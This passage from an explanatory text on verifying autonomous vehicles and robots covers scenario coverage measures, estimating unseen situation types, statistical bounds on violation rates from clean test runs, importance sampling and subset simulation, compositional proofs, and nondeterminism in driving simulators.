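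Whoever writes the list of tags therefore strongly influences the result. UN Regulation 185 makes showing coverage a legal duty. The EU's guidance on its own approval rules, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), leaves the list of tags to the manufacturer, and a short list is easier to cover than a long one. Even an honest list cannot reveal a type of scenario that nobody has thought to tag, as *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) notes.

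### The York situation grid

A *situation coverage grid* lists every combination of a few facts about the surroundings and shows which ones the tests have covered. Proma and colleagues built one for their warehouse vehicle from four yes-or-no facts: whether it is passing through a door, and whether it has detected a stationary obstacle, a person or another robot. These give 2⁴ = 16 situations. In the researchers' hypothetical example, the tests covered 12 of them and missed the four that combine a door with a stationary obstacle.

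They also recorded how often one situation turns into another. From the situation with nothing nearby, the vehicle has a 5% chance of meeting another robot at the next step, a 3% chance of meeting a person and a 1% chance of failing. A program called a model checker uses these figures to calculate the probability of a failure in fewer than ten steps. That probability is highest, at 0.44, when the vehicle starts with only another robot nearby, and lowest, at 0.11, when it starts with an obstacle, a person and another robot nearby. In this small demonstration, crowded situations were therefore not the most dangerous.

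The model leaves out the four missing situations, so its probabilities are based on the vehicle never meeting an obstacle in a doorway, and the true figures could be higher. The omission is obvious from the grid, and a tester can fix it in a simulator by putting a box in a doorway. But the grid cannot show differences within a situation. A person standing by a shelf and a person running across the vehicle's path both count as "person: yes".

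### Coverage of what happened

A scenario can contain a hazard that the system never meets, such as a cable that a survey vehicle never approaches. *Behaviour coverage* counts what the system and the other actors did during the run, so a person or a program has to review every recording.

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program, built at Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro. The team labelled 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from Nuro's cars with the conflicts each contained, such as a car turning across another's path. The 68 conflict types came from a study of human drivers. Because a human annotator needs 10 to 15 minutes per scene, the team trained a large vision-language model on a small set of labelled scenes and had it label 80,000 more. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to copy the large model's labels. SCOUT reads the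 internal signals that the car's perception software has already computed, so it does not process the video.

Yildiz and colleagues scored both models against reference labels on 2,000 scenes using the F1 score, which is 1 if a model finds every conflict and reports no false ones. The large model scored 0.84 and took 69.4 seconds per scene, while SCOUT scored 0.80 in 7.3 seconds. The paper calls the reference labels human labels, but they came mostly from an automated tool, so the scores measure agreement with that tool more than with people. The paper does not report how many of the 68 types the fleet had met.

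For measuring coverage, a false report does more harm than a missed conflict, because it hides a gap. Suppose a type of conflict never occurs in 90,000 scenes, but the program wrongly reports it in one scene per thousand. The records will show about 90 examples, so nobody will look for a real one. SCOUT also relies on the car's own perception. If the perception software overlooks a cyclist, SCOUT may overlook the conflict with the cyclist, just as an oracle that reads the vehicle's log repeats the vehicle's navigation errors. People should check a sample of the labels for each rare type before anyone relies on the count.

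### Simulators built from learned world models

Some newer simulators are *world models*, neural networks trained on recordings to generate the tested car's surroundings, including camera images, and to change them in response to the car. An engineer can request a "construction lane closure" in words, but the simulator may produce something else or fail partway. It can also produce a crash that no real car could have.

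*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage in three stages. *Requested* coverage counts the situations that engineers asked for, *realised* coverage counts those that occurred in the run, and *valid* coverage counts those that remain after removing duplicates and simulator errors ("artifacts"). If engineers request 20 kinds of situation, the simulator produces 16 of them, and 12 remain after this removal, valid coverage is 12/20, or 60%.

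They tried the method on 1,219 alarming events from a traffic simulator. Only 230 were valid failures of the driving software, and 690 were artifacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the map. The team then compared ways of choosing 100 events for closer study:

| Choice of 100 events | Coverage score | Valid failures | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.24 | 15 | 55 |
| For coverage alone | 0.24 | 17 | 58 |
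| For danger alone | 0.09 | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 0.23 | 99 | 0 |

Choosing for coverage alone was barely better than choosing at random, and more than half of the chosen events were worthless. WM-Cov kept nearly all the coverage and selected no artifacts, which is less surprising given that its selection formula penalises events already labelled as likely artifacts. The experiment shows the value of such labels, but not how hard they are to produce. The team checked 141 labels and found that they identified artifacts perfectly, but only 41% of all labels matched exactly, mainly because of disagreements over what counts as a duplicate.

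A second experiment used an actual world model with two driving programs, six descriptions of the surroundings and two run lengths. Of 360 requested runs, 304 were complete and 56 were partial. With one driving program, 84 of 90 five-second runs were complete, but only 58 of 90 7.5-second runs were. In one group of 15 runs, the driving program never responded, yet a count of requested runs would have included all 15 as tests of that program. Cui and colleagues do not offer these results as evidence of visual realism, so a complete run with the description "fog at dawn" may not look like fog.

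Applied to the survey vehicle, these measures would count different things:

| Measure | What it would count | What 100% could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial (pairs) | A 0.4 m/s current together with a 60 s dropout | Violations that need three values at once |
| ODD | Each type of seabed and each season in the stated conditions | A condition that nobody wrote into the ODD |
| Situation grid | Cable ahead, sonar lost and another vessel nearby, in every combination | The difference between a 5 s and a 60 s dropout |
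| Behaviour | Detours, aborted surveys and emergency ascents | A reaction that nobody listed |
| Valid (world model) | Requested encounters that the simulator produced without errors | Simulator errors that the check overlooked |

### Estimating what nobody has seen

All of these percentages need a list of what there is to cover. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, needs only a way of sorting encounters into types. Suppose the survey vehicle's operators have recorded 10,000 encounters in real use, and 40 types appear exactly once. Then

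probability that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types seen once / encounters = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%.

This is because an encounter picked at random from the 10,000 has a type missing from the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 40 whose type occurred only once. The chance of that is 40 in 10,000. The chance that the next real encounter is of a new type is nearly the same, so the operators should expect a new type about once in every 250 encounters.

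The estimate assumes that the encounters are independent and come from the same operational distribution as future ones. Encounters on one mission are often not independent, because the same current may flow all day. A new survey region changes the distribution. Scenarios from a falsification search cannot be used for the estimate, because the search selects for small margins. The count of 40 could also easily have been about six higher or lower by chance. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) derives the estimate's expected squared error, which depends on the unknown true probabilities of the types.

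Even if the 0.4% figure is correct, it could cover one unseen scenario type or several hundred. It is also not the probability of a violation, because the vehicle may handle most new types well. As *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) observes, not every rare case is difficult.

The estimate depends most on how the operators define the types. If they sort the 10,000 encounters only into "current" and "no current", no type appears just once, and the estimate is zero. If they describe each of the same encounters by its exact current, depth and heading, every type appears just once, and the estimate is 100%.

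Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect on real data from motion sensors worn by two people. When the types were 14 activities, most had plenty of recordings. Adding sensor tilt made 44 types and adding movement intensity made 78, and the share of recordings in types with few recordings rose each time. With still finer types, about 95% of recordings fell into types with fewer than five. This means that the data contain few examples of each of those types, not that 95% of future situations will be new. The recordings also overlap in time by half, so they are not independent.

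Engineers should define the types of encounter before they look at the counts, and put two encounters in different types only if the difference could plausibly change what the system does. For the cable rule, the length of a dropout matters and the colour of the seabed probably does not, although nobody can be sure the colour is irrelevant to a learned camera system.

### Passing hard cases and failing easy ones

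The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis doubts that any of these measures can support a claim of safety. Testers of ordinary software can check that their tests have run every line of code or every branch, but a neural network has no such parts. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), Sifakis concludes that "simple and relevant coverage criteria" cannot be defined for autonomous vehicles as they can for software and hardware. He especially criticizes manufacturers that cite simulated miles without explaining how these correspond to real ones.

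Testers can avoid the problem by concentrating on the hardest cases only if a system that passes a hard case also passes easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call this property rationality in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested eight openly available autopilots in lane changes, merges and crossings. In each test, a car with priority approached at the speed limit and another stood still beyond the point where the paths met. Moving either car further away makes the task easier, because any manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe.

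Five of the eight autopilots failed easier cases after passing harder ones: all four that use a neural network for the whole task and one of the four built from separate modules. These failures made up between 1.7% and 7.3% of the test cases in the kinds of manoeuvre where they occurred. The survey vehicle has no neural network but shows the same defect, since it passes in the strongest current and fails in a weaker one.

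The other finding is a bigger problem for coverage, because Li and colleagues showed that an autopilot restarted from a state partway through a test could behave differently than it had in the original run. A tester therefore cannot assume that one test of braking from 30 m/s to a standstill covers every speed in between. Apollo needed 26 m more to brake when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. Another autopilot accelerated safely through a junction, but when restarted from a point on the same path, it accelerated more gently and was hit. All eight autopilots were inconsistent in this way when accelerating, and seven were when braking.

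These results are strong evidence against reading a coverage percentage as a percentage of safety. They come from open autopilots, and commercial ones may be more consistent, but a manufacturer would have to show this. Li and colleagues still propose a coverage measure for autopilots that behave consistently, and they recommend designing autopilots so that it applies. They find it difficult to imagine how designers could guarantee this for systems that are a single neural network.

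The argument for measuring coverage is that it finds gaps. Ciuffo and colleagues see scenarios as useful mainly for keeping the risk analysis from omitting whole types of situation. An untested situation, such as an obstacle in a doorway, is worth testing whether or not the vehicle behaves consistently. De Gelder and colleagues likewise use their coverage figures to identify which data to add. The EU guidance also describes how engineers can improve the list of descriptors by comparing it with a new source, such as accident reports, and adding a descriptor whenever they find a scenario that the list cannot describe.

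Low coverage shows that testing is incomplete, but high coverage shows only that engineers have dealt with the gaps they knew how to look for. There is demand for better criteria. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) reports a survey in which about 30% of participants named the lack of comprehensive testing criteria as a problem.

### Inputs and internal states

Apollo's two braking distances show that a car's position, speed and surroundings do not fully determine what it will do. Its behavior also depends on the software's internal state, such as a stored plan or a record of recent commands. An autopilot could behave identically every time a tester repeats a whole run and still brake differently depending on how it reached its current speed.

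Internal states multiply the number of cases. If a program has ten internal yes-or-no settings, each external situation can occur with any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 internal states. The 390,625 combinations of eight parameters then become 400 million cases, and a test set that covers every external combination might test each one in only one internal state. A learned planner with a memory has far more than ten settings, most of them unnamed.

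A system's choices are as hard to cover as its states. In ordinary code, the survey vehicle's precaution against currents above 0.5 m/s is a visible branch, so a tester can run the vehicle in currents just below and just above that speed and would soon find the violations. A learned planner might behave the same way without any line of code that contains the number 0.5. The tester would have to discover the change in behaviour from outside, and would not know how many other such changes existed.

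Some of this can be tested. Yildiz and colleagues mention *parameter coverage*, which checks whether the tests have exercised the variables that influence a system's decisions. Testers can also use restarts, as Li and colleagues did, by saving the simulation at several moments and continuing from each one twice, once with the software's memory intact and once with it cleared. For the survey vehicle, they could save a run 1 km before the turn and restart the planner there, as if the vehicle's computer had rebooted. If the vehicle passes the cable at 540 m in the original run and 490 m after the restart, its behaviour depends on something the scenario's parameters don't describe.

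## From runs without a violation to a probability of violation

An official deciding whether the survey vehicle may work near cables also needs to know how likely it is to come within 500 m of one on a real mission, which a coverage percentage does not measure. Test runs without a violation can put an upper limit on that probability, but only if testers choose the runs in the right way.

### The 3/n bound

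Let p be the probability that a run breaks the rule. A single run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which a completely clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After n clean runs, testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, and one in a million takes about 3 million.

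The 95% describes the test method, not the particular vehicle. A vehicle that breaks the rule in at least one run in a thousand on average has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing the test by completing 3,000 runs without a violation. Concluding that there is a 95% probability that this vehicle's rate is below one in a thousand would also require an assumption about the rate before testing.

The 3 in the bound 3/n depends on the confidence level. At 99% the bound is 4.6/n, and at 50% it is 0.7/n. Kalra and Paddock noted in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At that level, 700 runs without a failure would be enough to support a bound of one in a thousand, but a component that fails exactly that often would have about an even chance of passing.

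The bound never reaches zero, however many runs are clean. Testers can also calculate a bound if some runs broke the rule. The 95% bound is 4.7/n with one violation and 6.3/n with two.

### What the bound assumes

Testers must draw the runs from the *operational distribution*, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Suppose half of all real missions pass near a cable but only one test run in 100 does. Then 3,000 runs without a violation include 30 near a cable, so the bound for those missions is 3/30, or 10%.

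Where a system is used can matter a lot in real traffic. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, robotaxis from the US company Waymo had a crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and human drivers also differ between cities, but a rate measured in Phoenix still can't be assumed to hold in Austin.

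Testers also cannot replace ordinary runs with harder ones, because Li and colleagues found that an autopilot can pass hard cases and still fail easier ones.

The runs must also be independent. If a simulator reuses one day's current and one pattern of sonar noise for a thousand runs, the runs are nearly identical, and in the extreme case they count as a single run.

The vehicle has to stay the same across all the runs that are counted together. If it breaks the rule on run 2,500 and the team repairs it, 500 clean runs afterwards count as 500, not 3,000. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault may be.

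Testers should set the number of runs in advance and count all of them. A team that discards each failed batch and starts again will eventually get a batch without a violation. If the true violation rate is one in a thousand runs, a batch of 3,000 runs has a 5% chance of containing no violations, and 20 such batches have a 64% chance of including at least one with none.

Finally, the test oracle must detect every violation, and the simulator must behave enough like the real vehicle and sea. If either condition fails, the bound applies only to violations the oracle flags in simulation.

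### Rates too low to test

Aviation requires far lower failure rates than one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil transport aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. By the 3/n bound, showing that an aircraft meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

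Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the same argument at NASA in 1993. They took a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this, they would have to run the system three times as long without a failure.

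Butler and Finelli also checked whether testers could extrapolate from earlier repairs. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

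The argument has an exception. If a system handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.3 years. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs per second, so the exception does not apply to them.

Kalra and Paddock applied the calculation to cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. An autonomous fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times more frequent than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that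 the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

### What has changed since the impossibility arguments

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and was adding more than 4 million a week earlier in the year. Kalra and Paddock were right to doubt that anyone could drive such distances before putting the cars on sale, since Waymo accumulated most of its miles while carrying passengers.

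The demonstration requires 275 million miles without a death, so reaching that distance is not enough by itself. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to give separate figures for fatal crashes. It also reports that the miles are all on city streets, whereas the benchmark of 1.09 covers every kind of road. The cars' software also changed over the years, so the total combines the miles of several versions. The evidence is now much stronger for crashes that cause injuries, with Clubic reporting a rate 82% below that of human drivers in five metropolitan areas.

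Computing has become cheaper as well. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very long simulated tests have become feasible. Though expensive, a test of the 3 × 10¹⁰ clean hours that Butler and Finelli's system needs would take 100,000 computers only about four months if each ran 100 times faster than real time.

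Littlewood and Strigini say that confidence is then limited mainly by doubt about the test oracle and the equipment that runs the tests. A tester who is 99% sure that the oracle works can't remove the remaining 1% of doubt by adding another billion runs, since a broken oracle would pass those too.

They also reject the common reading of their 1993 paper that testing can never support claims beyond one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and testing can show that some requirements are met. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold of 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. By the 3/n bound, a warehouse robot would have to handle 30,000 items without a failure to meet that threshold, which could be simulated in days.

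### Using evidence from before the tests

The 3/n bound is the same whether the vehicle is a new design or the tenth version of a proven one. *Bayesian* methods start with a probability for each possible violation rate, called the *prior*, and revise it using the test results. They can therefore give the probability that this vehicle will perform well, which the bound does not.

For a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure, Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure:

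R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

The numbers a and b represent what the engineers believed before the test. An engineer who starts with no information, in a sense that the paper defines, uses a = 1 and b = 0, so R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 100 failure-free hours is 91% and the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. With these values, the chance of repeating a failure-free test is 50% whatever its length, so the engineer would have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have a 50% chance of a billion more.

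A more favorable prior raises these figures. With a = 1, the prior counts as b hours of clean operation before the test began. The formula also works with missions in place of hours. Suppose the survey vehicle has completed 3,000 clean test missions and an earlier model completed 2,000 in service. If the engineers count the earlier missions in full, the chance that the next 1,000 missions are clean is 5,000/6,000, or 83%, compared with 75% without them.

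The earlier model had a different planner, though, so perhaps the engineers should count only a tenth of its missions, which gives 76%. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so the engineers have to defend their choice of fraction by argument. The official who reads the calculation can at least see that choice.

A good development process is weaker evidence than its supporters tend to assume. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nobody knew its success rate beforehand, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing.

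For very low rates, the result depends almost entirely on the prior. After only 1,000 hours of testing without a violation, an engineer with a = 1 needs b = 999,000 to conclude that the next million hours have an even chance of being clean. With that prior, the engineer already believed the chance was almost even before testing.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini put more weight on evidence that a system has no fault of a certain kind at all, which proofs and simple designs can provide. For example, an engineer might think it equally likely that the vehicle can never break the cable rule and that it breaks it once in 1,000 missions. A faulty vehicle has a 5% chance of 3,000 clean runs, so after such a record the probability that the vehicle is faultless rises from 50% to 95%. If the alternative is one violation in a million missions, the same record raises the probability only from 50% to 50.1%,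 so ruling out such rare faults requires other evidence.

### Why violations found by a search are not a rate

Falsification, the directed search for violations, needs far fewer runs than plain sampling to find one, but it doesn't measure how often violations occur. In the cable example, the search found a violation on its fourth run, which doesn't mean that the vehicle breaks the rule on 25% of its missions. Running the whole logical scenario gives 22 violations in 378 concrete scenarios, or 5.8%. This isn't the real rate either, because it gives a rare combination of current, drift and sonar dropout the same weight as a common one.

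The violation rate is the sum of the real probabilities of all the scenarios that break the rule. If the 22 combinations together arise on one approach in 100,000, the rate is one in 100,000, whatever share of the test runs they made up. The runs in a search that finds no violations don't reflect real probabilities either, so testers can't use the number of runs as n in the 3/n bound. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) write in *ScenicProver* that falsification is useful for finding counterexamples but gives no probabilistic guarantee.

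Testers could correct for a biased choice of scenarios if they knew how biased it was. They can't do this for a typical search, because it picks each scenario based on the previous results and has no fixed probability of picking any given scenario.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* also concentrates on dangerous scenarios, but it draws them at random with known probabilities. Each run then gets a weight that cancels the bias:

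w(x) = (probability of scenario x in real use) / (probability that the sampler draws x).

The estimated violation rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that broke the rule, divided by the number of all runs.

In real use, the dangerous combinations near the cable occur on one approach in 100,000. Testers can build a sampler that draws them in one run out of ten, keeping their proportions to one another the same. Each such run has a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. Out of 10,000 runs, about 1,000 break the rule, and the estimate is

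1,000 × 0.0001 / 10,000 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

Chance would typically move this estimate by about 3%. Testers would need about 110 million natural runs to reach the same precision. With only 10,000, they would have a 90% chance of seeing no violation.

Researchers have applied the method to aircraft collision avoidance and to self-driving cars. In 2023, for example, Feng and co-authors trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations more often than real traffic does, then weighted the results to correct for the difference.

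The estimate will be too low if there is a second kind of failure that the sampler never draws. Suppose that on one approach in 2,000, a faulty update has deleted the cable from the vehicle's chart, and the vehicle then drives across it. If the testers built their sampler around currents and dropouts and always gave the vehicle a correct chart, none of the 10,000 runs includes this fault. The estimate is still one in 100,000, with an apparent error of 3%, but the true rate is 51 in 100,000. The testers could not detect this from the results, because they calculate the error only from the runs they made.

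A common precaution is the *defensive mixture*, in which a share α of the runs comes from the biased sampler and the rest from the operational distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). If 9,000 of the 10,000 runs are biased, the 1,000 natural runs have a 39% chance of including the deleted cable at least once. A single such run would have a weight of 10 and raise the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. That is twice the true rate, but the testers would then look for the cause. The precaution fails if the testers' model of real use leaves out faulty charts altogether.

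### A guarantee for weighted runs

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turned such an estimate into a guarantee. With a confidence of 1 − β, the true violation rate is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)).

Z is the weighted estimate, N the number of runs, V the variance of the weighted results and W the largest possible weight, 1/(1 − α). The second term allows for ordinary scatter, and the third, which grows with the share of biased runs, allows for outcomes the runs may have missed.

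They compared importance sampling with plain sampling on a car that must brake behind another. An earlier calculation had identified starting positions from which the car could stop in time if it braked at 8 m/s². In simulations with braking at 3 m/s², 0.845% of those positions led to a collision. As the number of runs grew, the importance sampling bound approached this figure much faster than the plain sampling bound. With 100 times as many runs, the gap between the bound and the figure shrank by a factor of about 100 for importance sampling and about 10 for plain sampling.

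The other test used a simulated quadrotor that had to stay between two heights. From 100 million runs, the team estimated its true failure rate at about 1.37%. With a million runs, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38% and plain sampling gave 1.43%, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Only 15% of the runs came from the biased sampler, partly because its map of the dangerous region left out some failures.

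Both failure rates are close to one in 100, and the formula helps less with rarer failures. At 95% confidence, the third term is at least 8.6/N even if nearly all runs are natural. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes at least 8.6 million runs, compared with 3 million runs without a violation under the simple bound. The guarantee improves on plain sampling when plain sampling would already produce dozens of violations and testers want a tighter figure. For rarer failures, importance sampling still gives a good estimate, but it depends on the testers having found every important kind of failure.

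### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation*, which comes from structural engineering, splits one small probability into several larger ones. It uses the cable rule's robustness value, ρ, in metres. A vehicle can't reach a negative margin without also being below 5 m, 12 m and so on, so

P(ρ < 0) = P(ρ < 30) × P(ρ < 20 | ρ < 30) × P(ρ < 12 | ρ < 20) × P(ρ < 5 | ρ < 12) × P(ρ < 0 | ρ < 5).

The vertical bar means "given that". If each of the five probabilities is 0.1, their product is one in 100,000.

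Testers begin with 1,000 natural runs and keep the 100 with the smallest margins. The largest margin among those 100, say 30 m, becomes the first threshold. The testers then make small random changes to the scenarios they kept, accepting or rejecting each change by a rule that preserves the real proportions among scenarios below the threshold. This produces about 1,000 new runs with margins under 30 m, and the testers again keep the 100 with the smallest margins. They repeat this until a sizable share of the runs break the rule. Five rounds take about 5,000 runs, and in each round the testers estimate a probability of 0.1, which is easy to measure.

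The testers don't need to know in advance where the dangerous scenarios are, which is an advantage over importance sampling, but the margin has to shrink gradually on the way to a violation. When the cable is missing from the chart, the margin drops from an ordinary value to −500 m in one step, and no small change to the current or the drift produces that drop. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 1,000 natural runs includes a faulty chart. If none does, later rounds are likely to miss it too, because they build on those runs. The runs in each round also resemble the ones they came from, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

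### Combining bounds on components

Engineers can also test less by proving part of the claim. ScenicProver, the tool that Vin and colleagues built, combines test results, proofs and stated assumptions about components into a bound for the whole system. Each component has an assume-guarantee contract like those for the survey vehicle's navigation, planner and steering.

To combine two components, the tool adds their violation rates. If navigation, planner and steering each break their contracts in at most one run in 10,000, the vehicle breaks the cable rule in at most three in 10,000. Unlike multiplying the rates, adding them is valid even when the components fail together. The confidence levels multiply, assuming the engineers obtained each piece of evidence independently. Three bounds with 95% confidence each therefore give a bound for the whole vehicle with 0.95³, or about 86%, confidence.

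Vin and colleagues' main example is an emergency brake that must keep a car from getting too close to the one in front. It measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the middle one is too, whatever the camera reports. The team proved this and had a computer check the proof. The proof covered 35% of the situations, so they could run all their simulations on the other 65%.

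The second example is a drone that must keep its distance from a wall and the ground in wind. Here proofs and assumptions covered 53% of the situations. For each system, the team compared the combined method with testing the whole system for the same eight hours:

| System | Confidence | Upper bound on violations, whole-system testing | Upper bound on violations, ScenicProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | 99.8% | 8.45% | 5.41% |
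| Drone | 99.9% | 0.39% | 0.19% |

For the brake, the combined method did better in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in eight hours. In both examples, the bound shrank roughly in proportion to the share of situations that still needed testing. At that rate, the proofs would have to cover 99.9% of real use to turn a bound of one in a thousand into one in a million with the same number of simulations.

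Proofs are becoming quicker to write. The team spent a long time writing the proofs for the brake by hand, whereas the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. A proof checker verified both, so it does not matter much who wrote them. The sensor guarantees are a weaker point because the team assumed them. If a laser sometimes misreads distances in clear weather, the bound is wrong, and the simulations will not reveal the error because they cover only situations outside the guarantees.

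## Systems that behave differently in identical tests

Suppose testers run the same concrete cable scenario many times, with a current of 0.1 m/s, drift of 0.5% and a sonar dropout of 60 seconds. The position error adds up to 36 m, so the survey vehicle should pass the cable at 504 m, a margin of 4 m. But random noise in the sonar readings shifts the closest approach from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 2 m. In about 2% of runs, the shift is large enough that the vehicle breaks the rule. Testers can therefore learn little from a single run, clean or not, about how the vehicle behaves in this scenario.

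### Where the variation comes from

Testers should remove variation that exists only in the test equipment and keep variation that the vehicle will also show at sea.

| Source | Example for the survey vehicle | What testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate random choice | The planner tries random routes and picks the best | Keep it |
| Timing in the vehicle's software | A position message arrives just after the planner has started calculating | Keep as much as the real vehicle shows |
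| The simulator | The run sometimes starts before the simulated current has loaded | Remove it |
| Other actors | A fishing boat turns left on one run and right on another | Keep it, at realistic frequencies |
| Learning or updates between runs | The planner adjusts itself after each mission | Restore the same saved version before each run |

Simulators also contain deliberate randomness. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, describes, for example, a simulated laser sensor that occasionally loses weak reflections and background drivers that choose manoeuvres at random, with probabilities based on real traffic. Real sensors and drivers vary too, so a simulator without this randomness would be less realistic.

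Runs of the same test differ when several processors share the work and finish in a different order each time. The order matters because computers round decimal numbers: in standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. People often blame rounding itself for unintended variation, but *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) points out that rounding alone doesn't make runs differ, because the same operations in the same order always produce the same error.

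Timing is harder to classify. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, and found that the planner in each always gives the same output for the same input. However, other components send the planner positions and predictions at slightly different moments, so its inputs differ from run to run. A real car has such delays too, but an overloaded test computer can add delays that the car's own computer would not have. Testers can compare the two computers' delays by running some scenarios on a hardware bench.

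Learning between runs can also change how likely a system is to break a rule. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes tests whose probability of failing stays the same from tests whose outcome depends on what earlier runs left behind. Testers can estimate a single violation rate only for the first kind. The paper suggests telling the two apart with the *turning point test*, which counts the values that are higher or lower than both their neighbours. In a random series, about two-thirds of the inner values are turning points, so the margins from 20 runs should contain about 12. If the vehicle's margin grows steadily as it learns, there will be none. Testers can prevent learning from affecting the results by restoring a saved version before each run, but if the vehicle will keep learning in service, they need to save and test versions from several stages of its learning.

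### How much driving simulators vary

Chance and colleagues measured the variation between repeats of the same test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. Game engines are designed for speed and smooth images more than repeatability. The team sent cars and pedestrians along fixed paths at a T-junction in six tests, each repeated 1,000 times. No driving software was making decisions, so all the variation came from the simulator and the computer running it.

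In a test where a car hit a pedestrian, positions deviated from their average by up to 59 cm. The team considered 1 cm acceptable, and the deviations stayed below that as long as the computer ran at no more than 75% of its capacity and the team ignored everything after a collision. Under those conditions, the tests can be used to check a rule against collisions, since the first collision already breaks the rule, but not to judge what the car does afterwards.

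In a pilot experiment, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed to within a tiny fraction of a millimetre, and the other three deviated by about 10 cm. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation and might have concluded that the simulator was perfectly repeatable.

Osikowicz and colleagues tested the CARLA simulator with TransFuser++, a neural network that makes its own driving decisions. They ran 220 scenarios ten times each. In 96 of them (43.6%), the results were *flaky*, meaning they differed between runs of the same test. In one scenario, another car sometimes pulled ahead and cut in, causing a severe collision. In other runs, it was still behind when it changed lanes, and the collision was mild enough for the tested car to recover. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the recordings diverged almost immediately, which suggests that the cause is in how the simulator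 sets up a scenario.

The 43.6% figure may overstate the share of scenarios whose pass or fail verdict changed, because the team called a scenario flaky if the number of violations changed. A scenario with one collision on some runs and two on others would count, although the car breaks a "no collisions" rule every time. However, ten runs miss many scenarios that go wrong only rarely. The count of collisions with other vehicles varied more than the counts for most other rules, possibly because this version of CARLA had a known fault in its collision detection. If so, part of the variation came from the test oracle.

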